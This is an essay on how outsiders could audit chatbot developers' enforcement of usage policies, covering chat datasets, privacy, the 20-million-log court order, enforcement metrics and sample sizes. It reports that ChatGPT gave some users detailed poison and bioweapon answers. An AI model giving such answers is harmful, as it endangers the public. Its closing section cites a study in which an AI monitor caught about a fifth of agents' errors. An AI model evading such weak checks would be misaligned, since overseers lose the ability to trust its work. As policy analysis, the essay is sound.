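Even this public material was hard to get. X had turned down the researchers' formal request for data, and their method probably broke X's rules. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research by the watchdog AlgorithmWatch.

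All of these samples leave out what people did with Grok in private. Conger and colleagues reported that users could still make sexual content on Grok's own app and website, which the January restrictions did not cover. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity and was far more explicit than the pictures on X. It doesn't explain how it selected the conversations, so they can't be used to estimate what share of private use was sexual. Restricting the public account may have moved some of the abuse out of sight, which would look like an improvement in a sample of public posts.

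### Public collections of chats

Most chatbot conversations are private, so researchers have looked for ones that users agreed to share. The best-known collection is WildChat. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), it comes from a website that offers free access to OpenAI's models without an OpenAI account, where visitors agree twice that their conversations may be collected and published. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports that the first version contains 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024.

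WildChat is large, but its users are not typical. *AI Fiction in the Wild* cites research showing that power users dominate it, compared with a random sample of conversations from Microsoft's Copilot. It also leaves out people who would never let a stranger read their chats and businesses that use the API for their own products. But free access without an account may attract people who don't want OpenAI to know who they are. Violations could therefore be rarer or more common than on ChatGPT itself, and the data can't show which.

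In the later version, WildChat-4.8M, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in traffic from automated requests that repeated the same template, for example to translate text, and mostly excluded data from September 2024 onwards. If this traffic is left in, a few scripts could noticeably lower the measured prevalence. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which searched WildChat for faulty replies by ChatGPT, puts the openly available release at 3.2 million conversations, and an auditor can't assume that the restricted remainder resembles them.

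WildChat records refusals, since they are part of the text. It can't record warnings or bans, because visitors have no OpenAI account that could be warned or banned. At most, it could give a refusal rate for this group of users. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with 25 models, has the same limitation. Its users came to a free website to try out and compare chatbots, and many of their requests were probably tests of the models.

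### Donated chat histories

Users can also download their history from the developer and give it to researchers. These records are closer to what an auditor needs, because the conversations took place on the real product under a real account. European data-protection law gives people a right to a copy of their data, and ChatGPT has an export function.

Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, collected histories from 300 people this way. Their donors came from the research platform Prolific and described themselves as regular ChatGPT users, according to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026). *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses a much larger collection of 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, whom the researchers recruited through the crowdsourcing site Clickworker. The collection averages about 160 conversations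 per person, so a few determined rule-breakers could account for most of the violations in it.

Someone who has used ChatGPT to plan a fraud is unlikely to donate those conversations. Donors may also have deleted conversations before the export, and people whose accounts OpenAI has closed may be unable to export their data or may not be on such a panel at all. If banned users are missing, the enforcement rate will look too low. The prevalence of violations will probably look too low as well, because people who break the rules are less likely to take part.

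*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) measured some of this selection. It asked users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, to donate their chat histories, and compared the 237 who did with those who didn't. Donors had used chatbots for longer, disclosed more about themselves and were more often single. The most intensive users were less likely to donate, as were people with higher well-being. The study corrected for these differences statistically, but such a correction relies on what participants report about themselves, and few will report breaking the rules. Participants could also remove sensitive passages before donating.

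Some projects let donors pick individual conversations. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 donated transcripts from Replika and Character.AI. The researchers removed short chats and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity, which left 145. Such a sample is reasonable for a study of how companions respond to vulnerable people, but it can't be used to estimate prevalence on either service.

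Donated histories also contain little about enforcement. According to Karnam and colleagues, the ChatGPT export included profile details, conversations with their dates and models, shared links, ratings of replies and uploaded files. Refusals appear in the conversations, but they list no record of warnings, flags or suspensions. Researchers could ask donors whether they had ever received a warning, combining Klyman's ideas of donated logs and surveys. They would still learn only about the donors, and a donor may not know which conversation led to a warning.

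As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full log audit of a developer's usage policy. Such an audit would draw conversations at random from the developer's records, label them against the policy and match each violation with what the developer did about it. Chat collections and public posts can supply some of the conversations, but the developer holds the record of warnings and bans. Of the routes Klyman proposed, only working with a company could provide both the conversations and that record.

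## The view that outsiders should not read users' conversations

Auditing logs requires someone to read conversations that users never expected others to see. Opponents object that this invades users' privacy too much, and that the results might lead developers to treat their users worse. They can still accept that a random sample would give the best estimate of enforcement.

### Why a chat is not a tweet

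Tonneau and colleagues could label 540,000 tweets without asking anyone because the tweets were already public, but chatbot users write things they would never publish. In a court filing against the release of ChatGPT logs, OpenAI (2025) gave the examples of users drafting an intimate letter to a partner, asking about their immigration status and managing their money. Many chats also describe people who have never used the product, such as a sick relative or a difficult employee.

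Developers' staff and contractors already read some conversations, mostly ones that software has flagged. Supporters of audits can fairly say that one more reader, bound to secrecy, changes little for users whose chats are already under review. But an auditor who wants to know what the software missed also has to read unflagged chats. If 1% of conversations break a rule, about 99 of every 100 in a random sample break none. The objection still holds, because reading only the suspicious chats would defeat the purpose of the audit.

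Removing names gives users some protection, but not enough. OpenAI's process removes names, contact details and numeric identifiers but, according to the same filing, is not designed to remove medical details, finances or confidential source code. The remaining text can also identify its author. In 2006 AOL released the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two *New York Times* reporters identified one of them from her searches.

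The AOL case is a better argument against publishing such data than against letting an auditor see it. Anyone could try to identify the people in AOL's data, whereas an auditor can be legally barred from trying. An auditor who sees only one conversation per person also has less information to identify them with. Even so, a single long chat about a divorce or a rare illness may be enough for a reader who knows the person to recognize them.

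### The demand for 20 million chats

American judges have already weighed these arguments. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles, and the courts have since combined its case with those of other news publishers. The publishers say, among other things, that ChatGPT reproduces their articles for its users, and they asked for ChatGPT's conversation logs to find out how often it does so.

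OpenAI compresses old conversations for storage and said it could not search them without decompressing every one, so it and the publishers agreed to work from a sample. The publishers first proposed 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. They later asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In August they chose the conversations from a list OpenAI supplied.

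In October the two sides disagreed about how much of the sample the publishers would see. The publishers wanted all of it, while OpenAI offered to search it for passages that matched their articles and hand over only those chats. The publishers estimated that these made up 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. For the rest, classifiers would identify what people used ChatGPT for, and nobody outside the company would read the text. In a letter to the court, the publishers called the privacy concern a pretext for withholding evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2025).

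Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs in November 2025 and refused to reconsider in December. She found that chats containing no text from the publishers' articles were relevant too. OpenAI's defence is fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, and it rests partly on what people ordinarily do with ChatGPT. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards that Wang considered sufficient to protect privacy: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order on how the parties may use the evidence.

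OpenAI took its objections to the district judge, Sidney Stein, and relied on a 2010 decision in which an appeals court faulted a judge for ordering the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped conversations without limiting it to the relevant ones. Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. He reasoned that ChatGPT users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, so their privacy interest was weaker than that of people whose phones had been tapped (quoted in a later motion by the News Plaintiffs, 2026). He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome method.

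Stein endorsed Wang's rulings only narrowly. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, Stein found them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". A district judge applies that test to a magistrate's order, and an order can pass it without striking the best balance.

The reasoning also doesn't answer the ethical objection that someone who types a question to a company has not agreed to let a third party read it. The *Times* itself had successfully resisted handing over its staff's chats with OpenAI's models, partly by citing the legal privilege that protects reporters, and OpenAI asked why people outside the lawsuit deserved less protection. The cases differ because most ChatGPT users can't claim a reporter's privilege, but those users also had no chance to argue their side, as the *Times* did.

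### What became of the sample

OpenAI first delivered the logs on 15 December 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, or around a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. In March, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that Wang had ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected texts.

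In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the evidence. They allege that it replaced about 10% of the conversations they had chosen, half of them because OpenAI had deleted the originals in the meantime. They say the replacements left too few chats in which ChatGPT had searched the web. They also allege that OpenAI had 78 million de-identified conversations and the tools to search them all along. OpenAI answered in August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

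The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample, whose results have turned out to favour the company. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises an October filing in which OpenAI says its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. Such counts depend on what qualifies as a copy. Microsoft, another defendant, produced 8.2 million chats from its Copilot assistant. *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 59,545 of them shared at least 16 words with the publishers' articles, but only 24 replies met a stricter test.

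In early November 2026, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge can decide the main questions without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

### What an enforcement audit could take from the case

Wang ordered the sample to settle a copyright question. It does not yet show whether OpenAI enforces its usage policy, and the protective order limits what the publishers can do with it. The logs should show refusals, but an auditor would need to know which account each chat came from to learn whether OpenAI later warned or banned the user. De-identification is meant to remove that link, so OpenAI would have to attach its enforcement record to each conversation before removing the identifiers.

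The case shows that outsiders can obtain a large sample of private chats from an unwilling company, but they needed a lawsuit to do it, and a judge set the conditions. The first delivery also shows that a privacy measure taken far enough can make a sample worthless.

OpenAI's complaint about scale applies least to an enforcement audit. The company called the order "one of the largest transfers of private personal information" that a federal district court had ever required. The publishers needed millions of chats because verbatim copying is so rare, and they could search for it by computer. An enforcement audit would look for more common events, so it would need far fewer conversations. Even the Twitter audit labelled less than 3% as many items. Reading a few thousand chats in a secure setting, where nobody could copy them out, would intrude on privacy much less than the order OpenAI fought.

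OpenAI's alternative is harder to dismiss, since it would have spared nearly all users. It works for newspaper articles because a computer can match one text against another. Fraud and harassment have no fixed wording to match, and a classifier can't flag violations it doesn't recognise. A language model could still do most of the reading. OpenAI points out that it analysed a million messages for its study *How People Use ChatGPT* without any researcher seeing them. But somebody has to check such a model's decisions against real conversations, including ones it labelled harmless, or its errors will go unnoticed.

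The remaining problem is consent. A developer could state prominently that independent auditors may read a few randomly chosen chats, and let users opt out. But people who break the rules would have a strong reason to opt out, so the sample would be skewed in the same way as donated chat histories. Without an opt-out, the notice would inform users but not obtain their consent. No design gives an auditor both a fully representative sample and everyone's free agreement, so anyone who authorises an audit has to decide that its value justifies reading some people's chats without their consent.

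### Deleted chats and contracts without records

Some conversations are deleted before an auditor can sample them. ChatGPT users can delete a chat or start a "temporary" one that never enters their history. OpenAI's lawyers told the court in May 2026 that the company keeps even material marked for deletion for 30 days. According to the News Plaintiffs, the logs stay in searchable tables during that time, and OpenAI then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. Google keeps Gemini API traffic for 55 days. An auditor who sampled every month could therefore include deleted and temporary chats that would be missing from a yearly sample.

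Business use is harder to audit. The publishers say that OpenAI destroyed virtually all its API logs and told them it did not control the logs of ChatGPT's enterprise customers. Some businesses also have contracts for "zero data retention", under which the developer does not store their requests or the replies after processing them. For this traffic, a developer can still block requests as they arrive and count the blocks, but nobody can later audit the requests it let through.

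There is no public figure for how much traffic all this hides. OpenAI gave the publishers figures for deleted and temporary chats, but they are blacked out in the public version of the publishers' motion. According to the same motion, more than a million of the 20 million chosen chats, about 5%, had to be replaced because OpenAI had deleted them before delivery. That count excludes chats deleted before the publishers made their choice, so the full share of deleted chats is probably higher. There appears to be no published figure for zero-retention contracts. The missing chats could matter more than their number suggests, because someone who has asked for help with a crime has a good reason to delete the chat.

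Closing the gap by keeping more data would itself be an intrusion. In May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to delete. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* notes that the court ended this duty by October, but OpenAI had to keep the chats it had already preserved. (The publishers allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats despite the order.) Users who had deleted something private had no way to withdraw it. Auditors can instead sample within the normal retention period, keep only the sampled conversations until the work is done, and report which traffic they could not cover.

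### More surveillance and more mistaken bans

The last objection is that an audit that finds weak enforcement would end up harming ordinary users. If it found an enforcement rate of 20%, the developer would come under pressure to raise the figure, and the quickest ways are to flag more chats, keep them longer and close accounts on weaker evidence. Mistaken bans are common enough already, as the successful appeals at Anthropic show.

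An audit can also measure wrongful enforcement, but a random sample alone does this poorly. In the earlier example, a chatbot has 100,000 interactions a month, with 1,000 violations and 300 enforcement actions, 100 of them wrongful. A random sample of 10,000 interactions would contain about 100 violations but only about ten wrongful actions, too few for a reliable estimate. If the auditor also drew 150 cases from the list of enforcement actions, about 50 would be wrongful. This second sample intrudes less on privacy because the developer's systems have already singled out those conversations. It should include bans as well as refusals, since losing an account does more harm than having to rephrase a question.

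Even if an audit publishes both the number of violations missed and the number of harmless requests refused, people may not care about both. A newspaper will make more of a missed bomb threat than of a thousand nurses who couldn't get an answer about drug doses, and press coverage influences regulators. The worry about over-enforcement is therefore legitimate, but it is a weaker reason to have no audits, because developers come under the same pressure without them. When Grok's images caused an outcry in January 2026, X restricted the feature twice within about a week, and nobody had measured how many harmless requests the new limits would block.

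## What to record as enforcement, and when to check

Even if a log audit is worth the intrusion, auditors still have to decide what to count as enforcement. Tonneau and colleagues could check for hateful tweets after five months because a tweet stays up until someone removes it. A chatbot's reply, however, reaches the user within seconds or not at all. If a chatbot helped someone plan a fraud in September, removing the conversation by February does not help the victim.

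Waiting before checking the account still makes sense, because its owner can use it to break the rules again. An audit of a chatbot therefore has to record what happened to the request, whether the developer noticed it, and what became of the account.

### Three outcomes

The refusal rate covers what happened to the request while the user waited:

Refusal rate = violations that the model refused or a filter blocked / all violations in the sample

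In a long conversation, a model may refuse nine times and comply on the tenth, so the auditor should count a conversation as refused only if no reply contained the forbidden content. The same rule applies to chats that the developer cuts short. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems to be fixating on violence. Ending the chat prevents further replies, but the user keeps the earlier ones.

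The detection rate covers whether the developer noticed:

Detection rate = violations that software flagged or a person reviewed / all violations in the sample

A flag alone does nothing to the user, so it doesn't count as enforcement. Recording flags still helps auditors separate the violations a developer missed from those it saw and let pass. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), reviewers can dismiss a flagged case as low risk or harmless. If the auditors call the same case a violation, they disagree with the reviewer about the rule, which better software won't resolve.

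The persistence rate covers what happened afterwards:

Persistence rate after *t* days = accounts still available *t* days after the violation / all accounts with a violation in the sample

Reasonable values for *t* are 30, 90 and 150 days. Thirty days is enough for a quick response, 90 leaves time for warnings to lead to a ban, and 150 roughly matches the Twitter audit. The formula also works for custom chatbots and shared links, which let users show others a conversation. Outsiders can check these public items themselves, as researchers did for two weeks in the GPT Store. Auditors should calculate a separate rate for each, because a developer can take down a chatbot and leave its maker's account open.

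An account should count as "available" only if its user can still send requests. Anthropic lets banned users log in to appeal, export their data or delete the account, so a successful login is weak evidence that they can still send requests. Anthropic can also put a whole organisation on hold while a member's own account remains in good standing. Accounts that users close themselves belong in a separate category.

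### The same 100 violations

Suppose auditors find 100 violations, each from a different account. The model or a filter stopped 60 of them. Software flagged 35, including 20 that were stopped and 15 that the chatbot answered. The developer sent no warnings but closed 12 accounts, all after a flag. It closed five within 30 days, ten within 90 and all 12 within 150, so the persistence rates are 95%, 90% and 88%.

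Depending on which outcome it counted, the developer could report an enforcement rate of 60%, 35% or 12%. Each figure would be arithmetically correct. The full breakdown is more useful:

| | Account closed within 150 days | Account still open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused or blocked | 4 | 56 | 60 |
| Answered and flagged | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Answered and never flagged | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

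If any action counts, including a refusal, the enforcement rate is 68%. The other 32 users got what they asked for and kept their accounts. In 25 of those cases the developer never noticed, which calls for better detection. In the other seven it noticed and did nothing, so it should look at how it handles flags.

Even in the 68% figure, a refusal, which withholds the answer, counts the same as a ban that comes weeks after the user received it. Two real cases show how much this difference can matter.

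### The Tumbler Ridge account

DW reported that on 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company handled the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers, who considered whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning". The account was flagged for "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged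 months ago* (2026). Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, add that the systems flagged the user's conversations several times that June and that employees debated a referral.

An audit that checked only whether OpenAI had enforced its usage policy would have counted this case as a success. Software caught the violation, a person confirmed it and OpenAI closed the account. But the ban may not have kept her off ChatGPT. After her name became public, OpenAI found that she had used a second account, which its system for catching repeat offenders had missed.

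OpenAI contacted the police only after the attack. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April 2026 and survivors filed 30 more in September, according to The New York Times (2026). The survivors argue that the company should have gone to the police when it shut the account down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised for not alerting the police.

The case doesn't establish that OpenAI's threshold was wrong in general. The public knows about this account because of what its owner did later. Nobody outside the company knows how many other users it banned for similar messages, or how many of them ever hurt anyone. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) argues that AI companies should be more open about such decisions instead of reporting more users to the police. An audit could help by counting the accounts that OpenAI considered referring to the police but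 didn't.

### The accounts that asked about poisons

In July 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, and that some had received detailed answers. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) dates the requests to the summer of 2025, while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* says they have arrived since then. Experts on biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers accurate enough to be deadly. OpenAI closed the accounts and did not notify the authorities.

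OpenAI told the *Journal* that most of the requests concerned poisons. It said that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests and that it reports credible, real-world dangers to the police. The Decoder adds that executives had reportedly warned staff against models that refuse too often, because health researchers also need answers.

An auditor who checked only the accounts would find nearly perfect enforcement here and miss the model's failures in some of the most dangerous cases, which appear only in the replies. Even with the replies, the auditor couldn't calculate a rate for all such requests. These are users OpenAI knew about, so the detection rate among them is 100% by definition, and the published reports don't give the number who received detailed answers. Some of the banned users may also have had a harmless reason to ask.

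| | Tumbler Ridge account | Accounts that asked about poisons and weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Request refused or blocked? | Not disclosed | Not in some cases |
| Developer noticed? | Yes, through software and then reviewers | Yes |
| Account closed? | Yes, but the user had a second one | Yes |
| Police told? | Only after the attack | No |

In both cases "enforced: yes" would be a defensible entry, and it would leave out what people most wanted to know.

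### OpenAI's rule on telling the police

OpenAI's rule has changed since the company banned the Tumbler Ridge account. Gizmodo described an earlier version under which a human reviewer could report a user who posed an imminent threat to others. OpenAI said the account had not met its standard, which Geist quotes as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

According to O'Leary, OpenAI had already loosened its criteria in the months before the letter, with advice from experts on mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. OpenAI no longer required a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before it would see a risk of imminent violence. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account if it had discovered it in February 2026. O'Leary did not mention any review of accounts the company had already banned. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit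 ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported that the minister asked for one a week later. He wanted OpenAI to reconsider every message it had flagged in the past year for referral to the Canadian police.

On 28 April OpenAI published the looser rule. OpenAI now says it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Before, it said only that reviewers could notify them.

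OpenAI announced on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company didn't give a figure for any earlier quarter, a breakdown by country or the number of conversations that led to the referrals. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the looser criteria led to more referrals. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including the number of bans or of automatically ended chats.

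A referral can have far more serious consequences for the user than a ban. OpenAI's announcement linked to a report about a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his son. He spent 54 days in custody, was released with an electronic tag, and denies guilt. His lawyer says that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. An audit should record referrals separately from bans, with the date and the rule that applied, and check for both mistaken and missed referrals.

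### Following the sample

An audit that records these outcomes could start with a random sample of interactions each month. The auditors keep copies, since the originals may be deleted, and label each interaction against the usage policy in force on the day it took place. For each one, the developer supplies its record of blocks, flags and reviews, and later the account's status 30, 90 and 150 days after the interaction.

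The enforcement team must not find out which interactions are in the sample. If it did, it could close the worst accounts, and the audit would measure how the company behaves when someone is watching. Other staff will have to look up every account in the sample, including those with no violation, so that the list doesn't reveal which ones the auditors judged to have broken a rule.

Three checks can still miss a short suspension. OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after ending several of its chats over violence, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). An account paused on day 40 and restored on day 47 would look untouched at all three checks, so the developer should also supply a dated list of everything it did to the account, including warnings.

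Secrecy needs an exception for emergencies. If the auditors read what looks like a plan to attack a school, they can't wait 150 days to see whether the developer reacts. They should report it at once, record what the developer had done up to that moment, and put anything it does afterwards in a separate column. They should also keep the case in the study, because dropping such cases would remove some of the most serious violations the developer had missed and make enforcement look better than it was.

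### Accounts that close for other reasons

Some violating accounts would have closed anyway, for example because their owners had signed up from an unsupported country. To allow for this, the auditors follow a comparison group of accounts whose sampled interactions broke no rule. They match these to the violating accounts on things that affect closures, such as country, language, account age, amount of use and whether the user pays.

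Closures linked to violations = share of violating accounts closed − share of matched accounts closed

If the developer closed 12% of the violating accounts within 150 days and 4% of the matched ones, the difference of about eight percentage points is linked to the violations. The developer's stated reason for each ban is useful too, but a label such as "terms of service" can cover almost anything.

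Twitter's suspensions show why the groups need to be matched, in this case by language. In Tonneau and colleagues' pooled data, the many suspended Arabic accounts obscured most of the difference in suspension rates between users with and without a hateful tweet. Among French-language users alone, Twitter suspended 9.4% of those with a hateful tweet and 3.7% of those without one.

Matching can't guarantee that the comparison accounts haven't broken the rules. Someone whose sampled conversation was about a recipe may have asked for malware the day before. If the developer closes some of these accounts for violations outside the sample, the subtraction will make its enforcement look weaker than it is. To check, the auditors could read more of each user's history, which would intrude further on privacy, or they could use the developer's earlier flags to exclude the obvious cases.

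### Repeat offenders and new accounts

Accounts that repeatedly break the rules can distort the persistence rate. Suppose 90 accounts each break a rule once, another account breaks one ten times, and the developer bans only the last. It has closed about 1% of the 91 violating accounts, but that account was responsible for 10% of the 100 violations. Both figures are useful, so the auditors must state whether they are counting accounts or violations. A random sample of interactions leads naturally to the share of violations, because accounts with more violations are more likely to appear in it.

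The right response also depends on the user's earlier violations. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* describes guidance from November 2026 under which people who seek child sexual abuse material may get a warning or a temporary suspension, and repeat offenders may lose their accounts permanently. An audit that counted only bans would treat every first warning as a failure to act. For each sampled violation, auditors should record how many earlier violations the developer knew about, and report the developer's responses to first and repeated offences separately.

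A banned user can also come back under another name. OpenAI states that when it bans someone, it may ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. At each check, the developer should report how many banned users it has linked to another active account. This count will be a minimum, because it leaves out accounts the developer hasn't linked. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the 150-day check would have fallen in November 2025. OpenAI discovered the second account only after the attack in February, so the audit would have recorded a ban and no return.

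### When the rules change or leave room for judgement

The rules will often change during a five-month follow-up. The auditors can label each interaction by the policy in force when it took place, but the developer may respond under a later one. For example, if OpenAI did what the Canadian minister asked, it may have referred some users to the police in 2026 for messages it had decided not to refer in 2025. Those referrals would have been made under the new rule, so adding them to the 2025 results would make the old rule look stricter than it was.

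Monthly samples let auditors compare interactions from equal periods before and after a change. If the developer introduces a change gradually, as OpenAI planned to do with its October safeguards, the auditors should leave the rollout weeks out of the comparison.

Changes to a model behaviour policy can also affect the figures. Under the October safeguards, ChatGPT gives less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's reason for asking. A historian who gets a refusal hasn't broken the usage policy, so a rise in refusals after October wouldn't in itself mean that OpenAI was catching more violations.

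Many rules don't commit the developer to a particular response. OpenAI, for example, lists only actions it "may take". Under such a rule, an auditor can't call a warning wrong just because a ban was possible, but can report how often each response followed each kind of violation and whether similar cases were treated alike. If one user loses an account and another gets a warning for nearly the same request, and neither severity nor the users' history explains the difference, the developer is applying its rule inconsistently.

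One of the firmer commitments is OpenAI's stated aim to revoke access immediately once it finds an offence that warrants a ban, and the auditors can check how long that took. The promise to notify the police is harder to test, since people can disagree about whether a threat is imminent and credible. The auditors could give experts a mix of cases that the developer did and did not refer to the police, and ask them to apply the criteria in force at the time. The experts should not know what the company decided or what the user did next, because anyone who knows about the attack in Tumbler Ridge will read the messages from June 2025 differently.

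## How many interactions to read, and how labelling errors distort the result

The monthly sample must contain enough violations to follow, because interactions that break no rule don't help measure the enforcement rate. Nearly all interactions in a random sample break no rule, so the number auditors must read depends mainly on how rare violations are. There appears to be no published violation rate for any chatbot's usage policy, so the best available guide is Twitter, where 0.29% of tweets were hateful.

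### The arithmetic of rare violations

At that prevalence, 30,000 random interactions contain about 87 violations. If the developer acted on 20% of them, the margin of error (half the width of a 95% confidence interval) is:

Margin = 1.96 × √(*r* × (1 − *r*) / *v*)

Here *r* is the enforcement rate and *v* is the number of violations in the sample. The margin comes to about 8 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 28%. To plan an audit, the auditors choose a margin and solve for the number of violations:

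*v* = 1.96² × *r* × (1 − *r*) / margin²

Interactions to read = *v* / prevalence

A margin of error of 5 points requires finding 246 violations, which means reading about 85,000 interactions. If violations were as rare as violent hate on Twitter (0.025%), a reviewer would have to read nearly a million interactions.

| Prevalence of violations | To read for a margin of 10 points | To read for a margin of 5 points |
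|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,000 | 25,000 |
| 0.29% | 21,000 | 85,000 |
| 0.025% | 246,000 | 984,000 |

The table assumes an enforcement rate of 20%, but the true rate isn't known in advance. A rate of 50% is the hardest to measure and requires a sample of 384 violations for a margin of error of 5 percentage points. If 0.29% of interactions are violations, finding that many means reading about 132,000 interactions.

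In their simulation of Twitter's moderators, Tonneau and colleagues assumed that one person reviews 100 tweets an hour. At that speed, having three people read each of 85,000 items would take 2,550 hours in total, and chatbot conversations are usually much longer than tweets.

The 246 violations also give only one overall rate. If they were spread evenly over ten rules, each rule would have about 25, with a margin of error of 16 points. Measuring change also takes a large sample. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the enforcement rate from 20% to 30%, the auditors would need about 290 violations from before the rise and 290 from after it, which means reading 100,000 interactions each time.

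The formula for the margin is unreliable when counts are small. In the Twitter audit, 3 of the 32 hateful tweets in Portuguese had disappeared (9%), and the formula would give a range that starts below zero. Tonneau and colleagues used Wilson's method, which avoids this and gives a range of 3% to 24%. For English, where 15 of 58 had disappeared (26%), the range is 16% to 38%. The ranges overlap, so these figures are weak evidence that Twitter treated the two languages differently.

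A sample with no violations still sets an upper limit on prevalence. If the true prevalence is *p*, the chance that *n* random interactions contain no violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the "rule of three". After 3,000 random chats without a violation, an auditor can be 95% confident that the prevalence is below 0.1%. On a service with a billion chats a month, a prevalence just below that limit would still mean nearly a million violations a month.

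The same rule applies to enforcement. If the developer acted on none of 60 violations, its true enforcement rate could still be as high as 5%. But the rule is too rough for very small numbers. None of the six violent hateful tweets in Arabic had disappeared. For that result, the rule gives an upper limit of 50%, while an exact calculation gives 39%.

All these formulas assume that the violations are independent. If 50 of the 246 came from one reseller's network and the developer closed the network at once, those 50 would reflect a single decision. The auditors should then calculate the margin by account or network, which makes it wider.

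### Reading more of the suspicious chats

Auditors can find more violations for the same effort by reading a larger share of the chats that look suspicious. In this method, called stratified sampling, they divide the chats into groups, sample each group at a different rate, and weight the results to correct for those differences.

Take a million chats, of which the developer's classifier flags 10,000. A fifth of the flagged chats break a rule, and so does one in a thousand of the others. The auditors read 2,000 flagged chats and 8,000 unflagged ones:

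| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All chats | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Violations among them | 2,000 | 990 |
| Chats read | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Violations found | 400 | 8 |
| Violations found that drew action | 240 | 0 |
| Chats that each chat read stands for | 5 | 123.75 |

A simple random sample of 10,000 would have found only about 30 violations, compared with 408 here. But the auditors can't just divide 240 by 408, which gives 59%, because they read a fifth of the flagged chats and less than a hundredth of the rest. Each violation has to count as many times as the number of chats it stands for:

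Enforcement rate = (240 × 5) / (400 × 5 + 8 × 123.75) = 1,200 / 2,990 = 40%

Most of the uncertainty comes from having found only eight violations in the sample of unflagged chats. The expected number could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 15.8, so the unflagged chats as a whole could contain between 430 and 1,950 violations. The enforcement rate is therefore between roughly 30% and 49%. Reading more flagged chats would barely narrow this range, but reading 32,000 unflagged chats instead of 8,000 would halve it.

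An auditor who read only the flagged chats would report 60% with a margin of about 5 points. That figure is wrong because it leaves out a third of the violations, although its narrower margin makes it look more reliable than 40% with a margin of about 10 points. An auditor must therefore sample outside the developer's own flags.

Classifiers can miss far more than a third. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language model that checked the work of AI agents handling customers' transactions, and found that it caught only about a fifth of known error patterns. The study concludes that a checker like this flagging almost nothing reveals very little about how common the errors are.

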